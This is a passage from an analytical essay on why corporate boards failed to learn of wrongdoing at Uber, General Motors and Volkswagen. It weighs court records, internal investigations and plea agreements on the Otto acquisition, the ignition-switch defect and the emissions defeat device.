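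These events count against founder control as the main explanation for the secrecy. Once Kalanick, who had special voting rights, left as chief executive, reports to the board no longer went through him, yet his successor still received a false account of the breach. Sullivan had his own reasons to hide it, since it would have cast doubt on his work and on what he and Uber had told the FTC.

### The Otto report and the three seats

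Founder control might better explain what Uber's directors did not learn about Otto, a self-driving technology start-up that Uber agreed to buy in April 2016 for an estimated $680 million. Otto's founder, Anthony Levandowski, had recently left Google's self-driving car project, later called Waymo. In early March, before the deal reached the board, Uber hired the forensic consultants Stroz Friedberg to find out whether Levandowski and four colleagues had kept files from Google.

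Uber later stated in a court filing that on about 11 March Levandowski told Kalanick and others that he had found five discs of Google information in his possession. Waymo's lawyers added that three other people had confirmed he said something similar at a meeting that day. Benchmark alleged that Kalanick told the directors the deal was transformative but did not tell them about the discs or Stroz's interim findings in April. Stroz's final report followed on 5 August, before the first stage of the purchase closed, and Benchmark alleged that Kalanick withheld it too.

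In February 2017, Waymo sued Uber, alleging that Levandowski had downloaded 14,000 confidential files before he left. Uber dismissed him in May, after a judge ordered it to secure his cooperation or fire him. The companies settled in February 2018, during the trial.

The evidence about the discs is strong because Uber made the statement in its own defence, at a time when the fact could only hurt it. The evidence about the board is weaker because Benchmark made several of its claims "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party thinks is true but cannot yet prove. These include the claim that Kalanick knew of Stroz's findings when he asked for the seats. If Benchmark's account is accurate, Kalanick left out a crucial fact when he recommended the purchase. But the directors could also have asked what checks Uber had made and what those checks had found, since they were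 approving the purchase of a very young company from an engineer who had just left a rival.

Benchmark alleged that Kalanick had hidden the Otto findings and other misconduct to get the three seats. It claimed he knew he might lose his job over them and wanted to keep his influence afterwards. The other misconduct included Greyball, a tool that showed some city officials a fake version of the Uber app so that they could not catch Uber's drivers. *The New York Times* revealed it in March 2017. Benchmark alleged, again on information and belief, that Kalanick knew about Greyball and had not told the board. It also alleged that he had concealed that an executive had obtained the medical records of a passenger whom an Uber driver had raped in India.

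Kalanick's side first called the suit "riddled with lies", according to Fox Business' *Early Uber investor sues former CEO Travis Kalanick*. In his court reply, he called its basis "a fabrication" and accused Benchmark of waging a secret campaign against him just after his mother died, Fortune (2017) reported. Others doubted that Benchmark had known so little, and Fortune titled one article *Benchmark Capital Shocked, Shocked to Discover Kalanick's Flaws* (2017). Benchmark had been an investor for more than six years and, by its own account, was in regular contact with Kalanick when it approved the board seats. It dropped the suit in January 2018, when the Japanese group SoftBank completed an investment in Uber, so no court decided whether Kalanick had deceived the board.

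### How strong Kalanick's control was

The events that weakened Kalanick began outside the boardroom in February 2017, when Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, published a blog post about sexual harassment at the company and its personnel department's indifference. Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and his law firm, Covington & Burling, to investigate. They conducted more than 200 interviews and collected over three million documents.

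Uber released their recommendations on 13 June. The first was to "review and reallocate the responsibilities of Travis Kalanick". Five others concerned the board and included more independent seats, an independent chair to act as a check on management, and a new oversight committee.

A week later, Benchmark and other investors with about 40 per cent of the votes sent Kalanick a letter asking him to resign. They lacked a majority, but he resigned the same evening. Benchmark wrote that, in return for certain promises, it had not sued him for fraud or joined a public campaign to remove him. One promise was to fill two of his three board seats with independent people whom nearly all the other directors had approved.

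About two days later, Kalanick gave up the seat reserved for the chief executive and appointed himself to one of the three seats he controlled. At the end of June, he emailed that he was "not ready to sign" the document that would have made his promises about the other two seats binding. His appointment rights had not saved his job, but they kept him on the board while it looked for his successor. Benchmark alleged that he then interfered with the search and that several candidates withdrew because of him.

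Kalanick therefore had much less control than Holmes, whom no group of investors could have pressured in the same way. Uber's investors had considerable power throughout, but they used it only after a former employee, a competitor and a newspaper made the company's problems public. They might have acted months earlier if someone had told them about the discs or the payment to the hackers.

The three seats explain little about the breach. Kalanick had not filled any of them by November 2016, so no director he appointed to them could have helped hide it. As chief executive, he could keep the theft from the other directors even without a founder's powers. Expecting to keep a seat whatever happened may have made him bolder, but the court records contain no evidence that it did.

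Holder's reforms might not have revealed the breach either. Sharpe's doubts about outside chairs also apply to new independent directors. An oversight committee could have questioned Sullivan without Kalanick in the room, but Sullivan later misled Kalanick's successor, who had good reason to want the truth. The committee would have had a better chance of learning about the breach if it had also spoken privately to members of the security team, since about thirty people knew what had happened and it needed only one of them to disclose it.

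## Warnings lost on the way up: General Motors

Engineers, lawyers and crash investigators at General Motors each knew part of the ignition switch problem for about a decade, but hardly anyone put the parts together. At Uber, by contrast, about thirty people knew what the hackers had done and kept it among themselves. GM is therefore the best of the four cases for arguing that a board can stay ignorant without a conspiracy among senior executives.

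Most of the evidence comes from the investigation that Anton Valukas began for GM's board in March 2014. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). He found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up and cleared the chief executive, Mary Barra, and the general counsel, Michael Millikin, according to *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), a notice from NAFUSA, an association of former US attorneys.

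### How stalling became a matter of convenience

An ignition switch has to hold the key firmly in the "Run" position. Engineers measure how firmly by torque, the turning force needed to move the key. The switch in the Saturn Ion, the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small GM cars had so little torque that a heavy key ring, a pothole or the driver's knee could turn the key to "Accessory". The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the front airbags might not inflate in a crash.

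Raymond DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge of the switch, knew before production began that it fell below GM's specification. In February 2002 he had to either accept it or delay production to change it, according to Fortune (2014). He emailed the supplier, Delphi, to accept it, and signed the email "Ray (tired of the switch from hell) DeGiorgio". Valukas's team could not find anyone else at GM who had known that the switch was substandard.

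His colleagues soon saw the symptom without knowing the cause. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) recounts that during a GM test drive in 2004, a driver's knee brushed against the key fob and the Cobalt's engine cut out. Engineers logged the problem that November and took possible solutions to two committees that considered changes to cars in production. According to Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014), one of these, the Vehicle and Process Integration Review, drew its members from across the car's systems because they were supposed to notice when a fault in one affected another. That made it the right group to ask what else stopped working when the key moved, but the engineers investigating the Cobalt missed the connection with the airbags.

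GM's engineers classed the stalls as a matter of customer convenience, reasoning that a driver whose engine cut out could still steer to the side of the road. GM staff told Valukas that cost was irrelevant when safety was at stake, but because the stalls were classed as an inconvenience, the engineers took cost into account. They rejected several fixes because there was "no acceptable business case" for them. One was a change to the head of the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2015 press release, *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*.

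The engineers were probably sincere. In February 2005, GM sent its dealers a notice that blamed the low torque, warned of a "stall" and asked them to advise customers to take unnecessary items off their key chains. People knowingly hiding a deadly defect are unlikely to have described it to dealers. However, GM did not send the notice to owners.

Not everyone accepted the label. *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* (Jennings and Trautman, 2016) quotes a 2005 email from a GM employee whose car had shut off at 45 miles an hour after hitting a pothole. "I think this is a serious safety problem," the employee told several engineers and managers, and predicted a "big recall". So at least some of the people who kept the milder label had heard a good argument against it. Their tests were unlikely to change their minds, since one product safety team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving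 around a company car park (Insurance Journal, 2014).

No committee took responsibility for the problem. Valukas wrote that the switch had passed through an "astonishing number of committees" and that he could not work out who had made the decisions. Witnesses described two habits to him. In the "GM nod", everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan with no intention of carrying it out. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed outwards to show that the responsibility belonged to somebody else. These habits were probably old. Ross Perot, who sat on GM's board in the 1980s, complained that when employees of other firms saw a snake they killed it, whereas GM hired a consultant on snakes and then formed a committee.

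### The changed part and the unchanged number

In 2006, DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number. With a new number, anyone comparing two Cobalts could have seen that they contained different switches. Investigators later noticed that the accident data changed markedly around the 2008 model year, but GM's records listed the same switch for every car, so the investigators spent years looking for another explanation.

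DeGiorgio told GM's safety engineers that he had never changed the switch, and repeated this in a 2013 deposition. Emails contradict him, according to Jennings and Trautman. He has since insisted that he "didn't lie, cheat, or steal". Jennings and Trautman also report that he asked a safety committee to change the switch in 2005 and that it refused. This suggests that he did not keep the whole problem to himself, although he may not have told the committee that the switch was below specification.

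Valukas treated the unchanged part number as concealment. If he is right, one engineer withheld a crucial fact from his colleagues, and honest mistakes by the people above him kept the problem from reaching the board.

People outside GM connected the switch with the airbags as early as 2007. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, had commissioned a report that explained the connection, but its staff did not follow it up. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* called this "inexcusable". Because NHTSA had no sales or share price to protect, its failure is some of the best evidence that competent people can miss an answer in their own files.

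GM's own files had a similar weakness. The database it kept for the safety reports it had to send NHTSA covered dealers' repairs, customer surveys and lawsuits. But Glasscock, the judge who dismissed the shareholders' suit against GM's directors, noted that it did not include dealer bulletins or the system engineers used to track problems. A search of the database for the Cobalt would have missed GM's clearest descriptions of the stalls.

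GM staff began to notice in 2007 that Cobalt airbags were failing to inflate. In 2009 they realised that this might depend on whether the car's power was on. By 2011 they knew there was a pattern and that the ignition switch might be the cause.

### The settlement ladder

Warnings could also have reached the board through the company's lawyers, who escalated cases according to the size of the settlement. A committee called the Roundtable met weekly and approved product liability settlements between $100,000 and $1.5 million, and the Settlement Review Committee met monthly and approved those between $1.5 million and $5 million. Only settlements above $5 million needed the approval of Millikin, who as general counsel could have told the board.

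The size of a settlement is a poor measure of danger, especially when a defect causes many separate accidents. If ten bereaved families had each settled for $1.4 million, GM would have paid $14 million without any of the cases going beyond the Roundtable. Ten similar deaths should worry a carmaker more than one expensive lawsuit, but a rule applied to each case separately doesn't take into account how many similar cases there are.

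Glasscock's ruling describes the warnings GM's lawyers received, taking the facts from the shareholders' complaint and the board papers the shareholders had obtained. In 2010 and again in 2011, the law firm King & Spalding told GM that it might have to pay punitive damages over crashes in which a "sensory anomaly" had stopped the airbags from inflating. In April 2012 another firm, Eckert Seamans, connected the failed airbags with the ignition switch and gave a similar warning. That July, outside lawyers told GM that it would lose one of the cases and that its risk of punitive damages would grow while the problem remained unsolved.

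In April 2013, an expert working for the family of a young woman who had died in a Cobalt found that GM had changed the switch in 2006. He had taken two switches apart and compared them, which nobody at GM had done. King & Spalding then warned that a jury would almost "certainly" find the switch unreasonably dangerous. GM settled the case for $5 million, the most it could pay without Millikin's approval. Millikin testified that he did not learn of the defect until February 2014.

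The figure does not prove that anyone meant to keep the case from him, though it looks suspicious. Negotiators who can spend up to $5 million without approval have an ordinary reason to settle within that limit, and a family's lawyer who guesses the limit has a reason to demand all of it. Whatever the motive, the clearest warning GM's lawyers had received stopped one level below him, and he was the person best placed to inform the directors.

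The lawyers have a partial defence. ACC Docket's *A Failure to Start* argued that Valukas used hindsight to blame them for missing a trend, without showing that they could have seen it at the time. In its hypothetical example, ignition claims rise from 3 to 12 over seven years while claims about other parts rise too. Nobody without statistical training would have picked out the ignition, and chance alone will make claims about some component rise for several years in a row. Lawyers also disagreed about whether looking for trends was part of their job.

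This defence is much stronger for the years before 2010 than for those after. A lawyer needs statistics to find a trend in a dozen claims a year, but can understand a letter from GM's outside counsel about one fatal crash without them. By then the obstacle was that junior lawyers thought someone else was dealing with the problem. One of them asked about a recall, heard that the engineers were already working on it, and got the "vibe" that the lawyers had done everything they could.

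### What reached the board

Before February 2014, GM's directors received litigation summaries and many reports on other subjects, but Valukas found that the summaries did not mention ignition switches or airbags. Deadline Detroit reported that even in February, the board treated the first recall as routine at its monthly meeting. The chairman, Theodore Solso, later admitted that the board "should have known earlier".

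GM went bankrupt in June 2009, and a new company bought its business and appointed a largely new board. Engineers had classified the ignition switch problem as a "convenience" issue four years earlier. Nobody needed to deceive the new directors about that decision, because they never heard of it.

The shareholders emphasized the loss of the board's risk committee and the separate chief risk officer. The committee's charter had required it to review whether information about risks flowed promptly between departments and, where necessary, up to the board. Grant Fitz, who became chief risk officer in late 2010, told the committee that GM had lacked a "consistent and structured approach" to important risks. The general auditor, Brian Thelen, took over Fitz's duties in November 2011. When the audit committee replaced the risk committee in August 2012, its new charter left out the duty to review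 how information reached the board.

But the dates weaken the shareholders' argument. Lawyers warned GM about the airbags in 2010 and 2011 and about the switch itself in April 2012. The committee still existed then, but none of these warnings reached it. Its members looked at GM's "Top 25 Risks", and Fitz's plan described the risk from product quality as large recalls, expenses and bad publicity. A defect that GM still classed as an inconvenience would probably not have made the list. Thelen also kept reporting to the audit committee about risk. Abolishing the committee may have deprived the board of a chance to hear about the switch in 2013, but it cannot explain why the earlier warnings did not reach the committee.

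### Structural secrecy and the arithmetic of lost warnings

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of structural secrecy in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle disaster. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time, engineers analysed the damage, judged it an acceptable risk and recorded that judgement in the official papers. Their superiors read the judgement instead of the evidence behind it.

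She identified several reasons why this happens in any large organisation. Specialists know only their own part of the work, and others tend to defer to them. Managers don't have time to read everything, so they rely on summaries, which leave out doubt. Regulators depend on the company for much of what they know. All of these problems were present in the GM case. The people who understood switches did not understand airbags, the word "convenience" was passed on further than the test results, and NHTSA missed what its own contractor had written.

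A board can miss most warnings even when everyone below it is fairly conscientious. Suppose that a warning must pass through five levels of a company to reach the board, and that people at each level pass on 80 per cent of the warnings they receive. Only about 33 per cent of warnings (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) would reach the board.

With a second route of the same length and quality, for instance through the lawyers, the share of warnings that arrive by at least one route rises to 55 per cent. Each route fails 67 per cent of the time, so both fail together 45 per cent of the time (0.67 × 0.67).

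| Share passed on at each level | Reaches the top by one route | Reaches the top by at least one of two |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 31% |
| 80% | 33% | 55% |
| 90% | 59% | 83% |
| 95% | 77% | 95% |

Shortening the route to the board helps almost as much as adding another route. If each level passes on 80 per cent of warnings, a warning that goes through three levels instead of five has a 51 per cent chance of reaching the board.

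The 80 per cent is an illustration, since nobody has measured the true figure at GM. The calculation also assumes that each level decides independently, that a warning either arrives intact or disappears, that nobody raises it again, and that the two routes fail independently of each other.

The last two of these assumptions did not hold at GM, and their failures have opposite effects. If ten warnings each had an independent 33 per cent chance of reaching the board, the chance of at least one arriving would be about 98 per cent. GM had far more than ten warnings in twelve years, so bad luck at each level cannot explain the board's ignorance, and a common cause must have stopped most of them.

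The most likely candidate is the engineers' labeling of stalling as not a safety problem. After that, each new report of a stall got the same answer, however many people sent one. The lawyers' route was not independent either, because the lawyers relied on GM engineers to explain the crashes, and those engineers believed that the switch had never changed. When two routes share a mistake like this, the second adds much less than it appears to in the table, and in the worst case it adds nothing.

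The label also determined when the legal deadline started. American law gives a carmaker five working days to notify NHTSA once it has decided in good faith that a defect affects safety. Staff therefore face no deadline under this rule until they call the defect a safety problem.

### What GM admitted in 2015

In September 2015, GM signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but drop them if the company keeps its promises. Prosecutors charged GM with concealing the defect from NHTSA and with wire fraud. GM paid $900 million, accepted an independent monitor and agreed that a detailed statement of facts was true. Bloomberg (2015) reported that prosecutors charged no individuals. It linked the switch to at least 124 deaths, while GM had by then acknowledged 15.

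The admissions make an innocent explanation of the last two years hard to believe. By the spring of 2012, GM staff investigating the crashes knew that the switch could disable the airbags, and they knew of several deaths in which it might have played a part. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, this knowledge extended "well above the ranks of investigating engineers" to certain supervisors and lawyers. GM did not tell NHTSA until about twenty months later. In the meantime, its dealers sold used cars with the defective switch and certified that the cars' ignition systems met all safety standards.

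According to the department, GM withheld information during the delay. GM normally handled possible defects through a formal recall process, but the staff responsible for that process took active steps to keep the airbag inquiry "offline", meaning outside it, until GM could "fully package, present, explain and handle" the problem. On at least two occasions, GM employees also gave NHTSA misleading assurances that the company acted promptly on safety defects. NHTSA still had doubts, and in July 2013 one of its directors emailed GM that people saw the company as "slow to communicate, slow to act". The email reached members of GM's management.

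The last stage was slow too. According to NHTSA (2014), a team of GM executives met on 17 December 2013 but did not agree to report the defect, and one of them asked what the rush was. They did not meet again until 31 January 2014, when they agreed to report it. Valukas attributed some of the hesitation to poor data about which cars had the defect and how many people it had hurt, which is plausible given the unchanged part number. But GM could have recalled the cars it already knew were dangerous while it investigated the rest.

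Until about 2011, warnings being lost on the way up explains most of what happened, though DeGiorgio's silence is an important exception. From the spring of 2012, some middle-ranking staff understood the danger and chose to delay. They hid it from NHTSA and the public, and there is no good evidence that they set out to deceive the directors. But senior executives normally heard about serious defects through the recall process, so keeping the inquiry outside it kept the news from them as well.

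Some of the evidence points instead to pressure and deniability. NHTSA found GM training materials that discouraged employees from using words such as "defect", "dangerous" and "safety related". The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released* noted that Valukas had found employees reluctant to put safety concerns on paper. GM may have wanted mainly to protect itself in lawsuits, a common reason for such advice. But when engineers have to avoid words like "dangerous", people higher up read a milder description of the problem.

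### Whether Valukas protected senior management

The harshest criticism of the report came from the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, whose *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) called it "little more than an elaborate whitewash". Twelve days later, the group's director, Clarence Ditlow, wrote to Valukas that his report amounted to "a corporate defense against criminal charges" (Center for Auto Safety, 2014).

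Ditlow's best argument is against the claim that GM's staff did not see stalling as a safety problem. On 26 May 2004, GM's recall committee approved a recall of the Oldsmobile Bravada and GMC Envoy because an electrical fault could make them stall. In its notice to NHTSA, GM said that a crash could follow without warning. GM had also lost a federal court case in the 1970s over a part that made engines stop. Six months after the 2004 recall, GM engineers began treating the Cobalt's stalls as an inconvenience.

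This seriously weakens the idea that GM as a whole did not know better. It is weaker evidence about the Cobalt's engineers, who may never have heard of a recall of two larger vehicles. GM had also agreed to that recall only after a long dispute with NHTSA. But GM's product investigations staff had dealt with NHTSA over it, and their job was to spot such connections. Valukas described the staff's discussions with NHTSA but did not mention that they ended in a recall.

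Ditlow also complained that Valukas had not examined 2,039 reports that GM had sent to NHTSA about deaths and injuries in the recalled models. Many of these accidents presumably had nothing to do with the switch, but the reports were an obvious place to look for earlier warnings. The public radio station WBOI (2014) reported that Valukas told Congress he had seen only limited records from Delphi and had not been able to speak to its employees.

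Jennings and Trautman make a subtler criticism. They argue that lawyers hired by a company tend to look for a deliberate choice of money over safety, and to report that they found none. In their view, pressure to cut costs works less consciously, by making engineers inclined to see a problem as minor. Valukas came close to this view himself, writing that he could not rule out that cost-cutting had delayed a solution, because GM had reduced its engineering staff and the remaining engineers believed they had no money for improvements. Barra gave employees a more comforting summary, saying that Valukas had found no evidence that anyone traded safety against cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*.

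Valukas was not a neutral investigator either. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York addressed the deferred prosecution agreement to him and two colleagues, which indicates that his firm was also representing GM in the criminal case (*United States of America v. $900,000,000 in United States Currency*, 2015). A lawyer in that position has a reason to blame middle managers. But prosecutors could demand documents and testimony themselves. They praised GM's internal investigation as "swift and robust", and after eighteen months of their own work they did not accuse Barra, Millikin or any director of having known. That makes it fairly likely that Valukas was right about what the people at the top knew.

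They may still have been responsible for not knowing. At the Senate hearing where Valukas testified in July 2014, Senator Claire McCaskill asked how Millikin had kept his job when his own department had seen the evidence for years. ACC Docket, otherwise protective of company lawyers, said Valukas might have been too lenient on the senior ones, who had become isolated from their staff. Even without knowing about the switch, Millikin could have seen that a rule based only on the size of a settlement might keep a fatal defect from him, and he could have asked to see every case that involved a death.

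## Pressure and deniability: Volkswagen

Unlike at GM, several senior managers at Volkswagen understood the problem from the start, because their department had deliberately created it. In November 2006, engineers took their doubts about engine software to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. He decided to use it and told them, in substance, not to get caught. The dispute since then has been over how far above him people knew.

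Critics often explain the case as pressure with deniability, in which the leaders set an impossible target and did not ask how their staff had met it. Deniability can develop without anyone planning it, through many small decisions by subordinates about what to write down and whom to invite to meetings.

### A target with too many conditions

In 2006, Volkswagen's management board planned to win a larger share of the American car market with a clean, economical diesel engine, according to *Beschluss II ZB 9/23* (2025), an order by the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, in a related investor case. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air, and much stricter American limits on these gases were due to take full effect with the 2007 models.

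Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in March 2017. It agreed that the statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* was true. According to the statement, which identifies the managers involved only by letters, three of them realised that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the new limits and attract enough American customers.

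So Volkswagen may have been able to build an engine that met emissions limits without cheating, but not one that would sell well. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary that was developing a larger engine, shows the trade-off most clearly. Its cars cleaned their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. Injecting enough of it on the road would have meant a bigger tank, less boot space and more frequent servicing. Audi's engineers instead wrote software that injected less fluid in normal driving than in official tests.

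Somebody senior could have relaxed one of these conditions by accepting a smaller boot, a higher price or a later launch. The admitted facts do not show that anyone asked the management board to do so. They also do not describe executives refusing to listen or any threats against staff. They do establish that the project was an important strategic goal, that managers thought they could not achieve it honestly, and that they cheated. It is reasonable to infer that pressure from the top caused the cheating, but the admitted facts do not prove it.

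### Good news from a machine

American regulators measure a car's exhaust while it drives on a set of rollers, called a dynamometer, following a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the schedule and ran the emission controls properly during the test. On the road it cut them back so far that the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount. American law calls such software a defeat device. Volkswagen's engineers had borrowed the idea from Audi, and in May 2006 one of them warned colleagues by email that the function was pure "cycle-beating" and that they absolutely could not use it in the American project.

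The device also produced reassuring paperwork, because every model passed the official test and regulators certified it for sale. A director who asked whether the new engine met the American limits would have been told that it did, and could have seen the certificates. As in the brake example, the passed certification test was a half-truth, but here the car was designed to produce it.

A better question would have been how Volkswagen had met the limits without the drawbacks its own engineers expected. But a director could not have asked this without knowing about those drawbacks.

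### Objections that managers overruled

Volkswagen engineers complained to the head of engine development in 2006, with the support of their immediate supervisors. The team argued again in October 2007 at what the statement of facts calls a "contentious meeting", and a new head of the department let the project continue.

The problem resurfaced in 2012, when parts began to fail in cars on American roads. Engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode during ordinary driving, which strained the exhaust system. They explained this in separate meetings to two senior managers, one in engine development and one in quality management and product safety. Both managers told them to destroy the document they had used to explain the software. Colleagues then proposed to make the device more precise by checking whether the steering wheel moved, because it stays still when a car is tested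 on rollers. Some employees objected again, but the engine development manager approved the change in April 2013. That July he took charge of all development for the Volkswagen brand, where he managed about 10,000 people.

Volkswagen's engineers described the problem accurately to people with the authority to stop it, and those people kept it from going further. This is strong evidence that the warnings did not get lost on the way up. A second route, through product safety, failed in the same way. At GM, people on both routes shared a mistaken belief, whereas at Volkswagen a manager on each route chose to conceal the problem.

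Up to this level, people deliberately withheld information, probably because of pressure. It is harder to establish whether deniability explains why those higher up did not know, though there are some signs of it. In May 2014 a manager asked a subordinate to "please treat confidentially" the emissions problem. In September 2015 an in-house lawyer advised staff to keep new data on USB drives and to save only final versions on the company's system, and only if necessary. He had already told engineers that an order to preserve documents was coming and that they should check their files, which several took as a hint to delete them. About 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

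But according to the statement of facts, employees deleted files to protect Volkswagen and themselves from prosecution. That is a different motive from keeping a chief executive from knowing about a problem.

### The note of May 2014

The secret began to come out in the spring of 2014. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, had tested diesel cars on the road and found that two Volkswagens far exceeded emissions limits. Oliver Schmidt, who ran the office that dealt with American regulators, heard about the results by 2 April. That day he wrote to a colleague, "It should first be decided whether we are honest" (quoted in an FBI agent's affidavit, Dinsmore, 2016, *Text of the criminal complaint charging Volkswagen engineer Oliver Schmidt with conspiracy*). On 20 May, Schmidt sent the head of Volkswagen's American subsidiary an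 analysis of possible penalties, which listed up to $37,500 a car for 500,000 to 600,000 cars. That comes to as much as $22.5 billion.

Three days later, the head of quality assurance wrote to Martin Winterkorn, who had been chief executive since 2007. The Bundesgerichtshof reprinted part of the note, in which he reported that Volkswagen cars had exceeded the limits by a factor of 15 to 35, that the researchers wanted a comment and that engine developers had set up a task force. He promised further reports, but the reprinted part does not mention a cause.

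A page by Bernd Gottweis, a senior manager responsible for product safety, was placed behind this note. In an indictment of Winterkorn, American prosecutors alleged that Gottweis had given a more serious warning: Volkswagen had no well-grounded explanation for the results, and the authorities would probably check the cars for software that recognised tests. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CEO of Volkswagen AG Charged with Conspiracy and Wire Fraud* (2018) summarises the indictment. The Bundesgerichtshof describes the page only as a chronology of the company's dealings with Californian regulators.

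If the prosecutors are right about the second page, the two pages were close to ideal for deniability. The first described the symptom without the cause, and the second mentioned the cause only as something that outsiders might suspect. Winterkorn could have read both and still said truthfully that nobody had told him about a defeat device, though he would have had good reason to ask whether the cars contained one. The court's account of the facts mentions no reply from him, and the fact that the note was addressed to him does not prove that he read it.

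The prosecutors went further and alleged that Winterkorn had learned of the cheating itself in May 2014. In a civil suit, the SEC (2019) alleged that senior executives knew about the excess emissions while Volkswagen sold more than $13 billion in bonds and similar securities to American investors between April 2014 and May 2015. A Volkswagen spokesman replied that the SEC was repeating "unproven claims" and did not accuse anyone involved in selling the bonds of knowing about the emissions, Fortune (2019) reported. The note proves at most knowledge that the cars polluted too much, not knowledge of why they did. Volkswagen maintains that the people who prepared its 2014 accounts thought they could fix the problem fairly cheaply.

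Over the following months, employees gave the Californian regulators a series of false explanations. In December 2014, Volkswagen recalled 280,000 American cars for a software update that it presented as an improvement. On the older cars, the update also installed the steering-wheel check, which made the defeat device more effective. The regulators tested updated cars, found that they still polluted too much and told Volkswagen so on 8 July 2015. They threatened not to approve the 2016 models, and with a year's diesel sales at risk, senior management asked for a briefing.

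### Five accounts of one meeting

The briefing took place at headquarters in Wolfsburg on 27 July 2015. Dinsmore relied mainly on two engineers who were cooperating with the FBI. They said that employees had explained the defeat device to Volkswagen's "executive management" and had assured them that American regulators did not know about it. The executives then authorised its continued concealment. Before the meeting, the staff had charted how a coming conversation with the regulators might end, and had written "Indictment?" under the bad outcome.

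The 2018 indictment alleges that Winterkorn chaired the meeting and agreed to keep deceiving the regulators. He has denied wrongdoing. Herbert Diess, who had joined from BMW weeks earlier and later became chief executive, also attended, according to IndustryWeek's *Ex-VW CEO Winterkorn Charged By US in Diesel-Cheating Case*.

Volkswagen's 2017 admissions are much vaguer. The company confirmed that employees gave a presentation that day to "supervisors", which the statement of facts defines as senior employees below the management board. Two such managers attended "among others", which leaves open whether Winterkorn was there. The company and the prosecutors agreed on this text while individuals were still being investigated, and both had reasons not to settle the point.

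In 2021, the law firm Gleiss Lutz finished an inquiry for the supervisory board. It had screened 1.6 million files and drawn on more than 1,550 interviews. Volkswagen announced that the board had concluded, based on the firm's opinion, that Winterkorn had been negligent from 27 July 2015 onwards. The board found that he had failed to find out promptly and fully why the cars contained the software, and had not made sure that American regulators got truthful answers.

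| Account | Standing | What happened on 27 July 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Dinsmore, 2016 | Sworn allegation | Executives heard about the defeat device and authorised further concealment |
| Plea agreement, U.S. Department of Justice, 2017 | Facts that Volkswagen admitted | Employees briefed managers below the management board, "among others" |
| Indictment, U.S. Department of Justice, 2018 | Charges that no court has tried | Winterkorn heard how Volkswagen was deceiving regulators and agreed to continue |
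| Gleiss Lutz, as reported by Volkswagen, 2021 | Inquiry for the supervisory board | From this day, Winterkorn negligently failed to clarify the facts |
| Annual report, Volkswagen, 2025 | Company's position in lawsuits | No account of the meeting; individual members of the management board gradually understood the cause that summer |

The accounts overlap considerably, despite years of litigation. The supervisory board chose 27 July as the starting date, accepting that Winterkorn learned enough that day to be obliged to ask questions. The remaining disagreement is whether he failed to investigate a deception or approved it.

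Everyone who has given an answer had something at stake. The two engineers talked in return for a promise that American prosecutors would not charge them. Schmidt pleaded guilty and also implicated his superiors. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen's management instructed him after the July meeting to approach a senior Californian official. A manager facing prison has an obvious motive to say that he was following orders, though Schmidt still received seven years. Volkswagen faces investors' claims of about €8.6 billion that depend partly on what its management board knew. Negligence was also a convenient finding, because liability insurance for directors generally excludes deliberate breaches of duty, and the insurers had agreed to pay €270 million. None of this shows that Gleiss Lutz was wrong.

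The next events are better documented. On 17 August, Schmidt wrote that another manager had told him one of the two engineers should stay away from a meeting with the Californian regulators so that the engineer "would not have to consciously" lie. This is the clearest example of deniability in the case, although it was meant to protect an engineer and not the chief executive. The next day, managers approved a script for the meeting that continued to hide the device. The engineer went anyway and, against his instructions, told the regulators that the cars treated their exhaust differently on the rollers and on the road.

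Three weeks of evasion after the July meeting are hard to reconcile with an order from Winterkorn to tell the truth. They would make sense if he approved the concealment, or if he listened to the presentation and gave no clear instruction. Pressure with deniability predicts the second, but the public evidence does not rule out either.

### The board that was not in the room

Winterkorn reported to the supervisory board, as Holmes and Kalanick did to their boards, so its members may have known nothing even if he knew everything.

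Volkswagen formally admitted the defeat device to two American regulators on 3 September 2015. The Environmental Protection Agency made the matter public on 18 September, 53 days after the July meeting. Neither the annual report nor Volkswagen's announcement about Gleiss Lutz gives a date on which anyone informed the supervisory board. Unless someone told the board before 3 September, the regulators received the admission before the directors who were supposed to oversee Winterkorn heard about the device.

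Volkswagen says in an undated statement that it did not tell investors sooner because its American law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, had advised that the authorities would probably work out a solution with the company first and announce it jointly. This might justify not telling the stock market, but it is a weak reason for not telling the supervisory board, which could have kept the matter confidential and whose job included asking whether the advice was right.

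Outsiders have struggled to find out what the supervisory board knew. In 2017, at the request of three American funds, a court in Celle ordered a special audit of both boards' conduct from June 2006. Volkswagen challenged the order in Germany's constitutional court and won in 2022. The Celle court rejected the audit in 2024, and the funds appealed. Gleiss Lutz, which the supervisory board had hired, examined the members of the management board but not those of the supervisory board.

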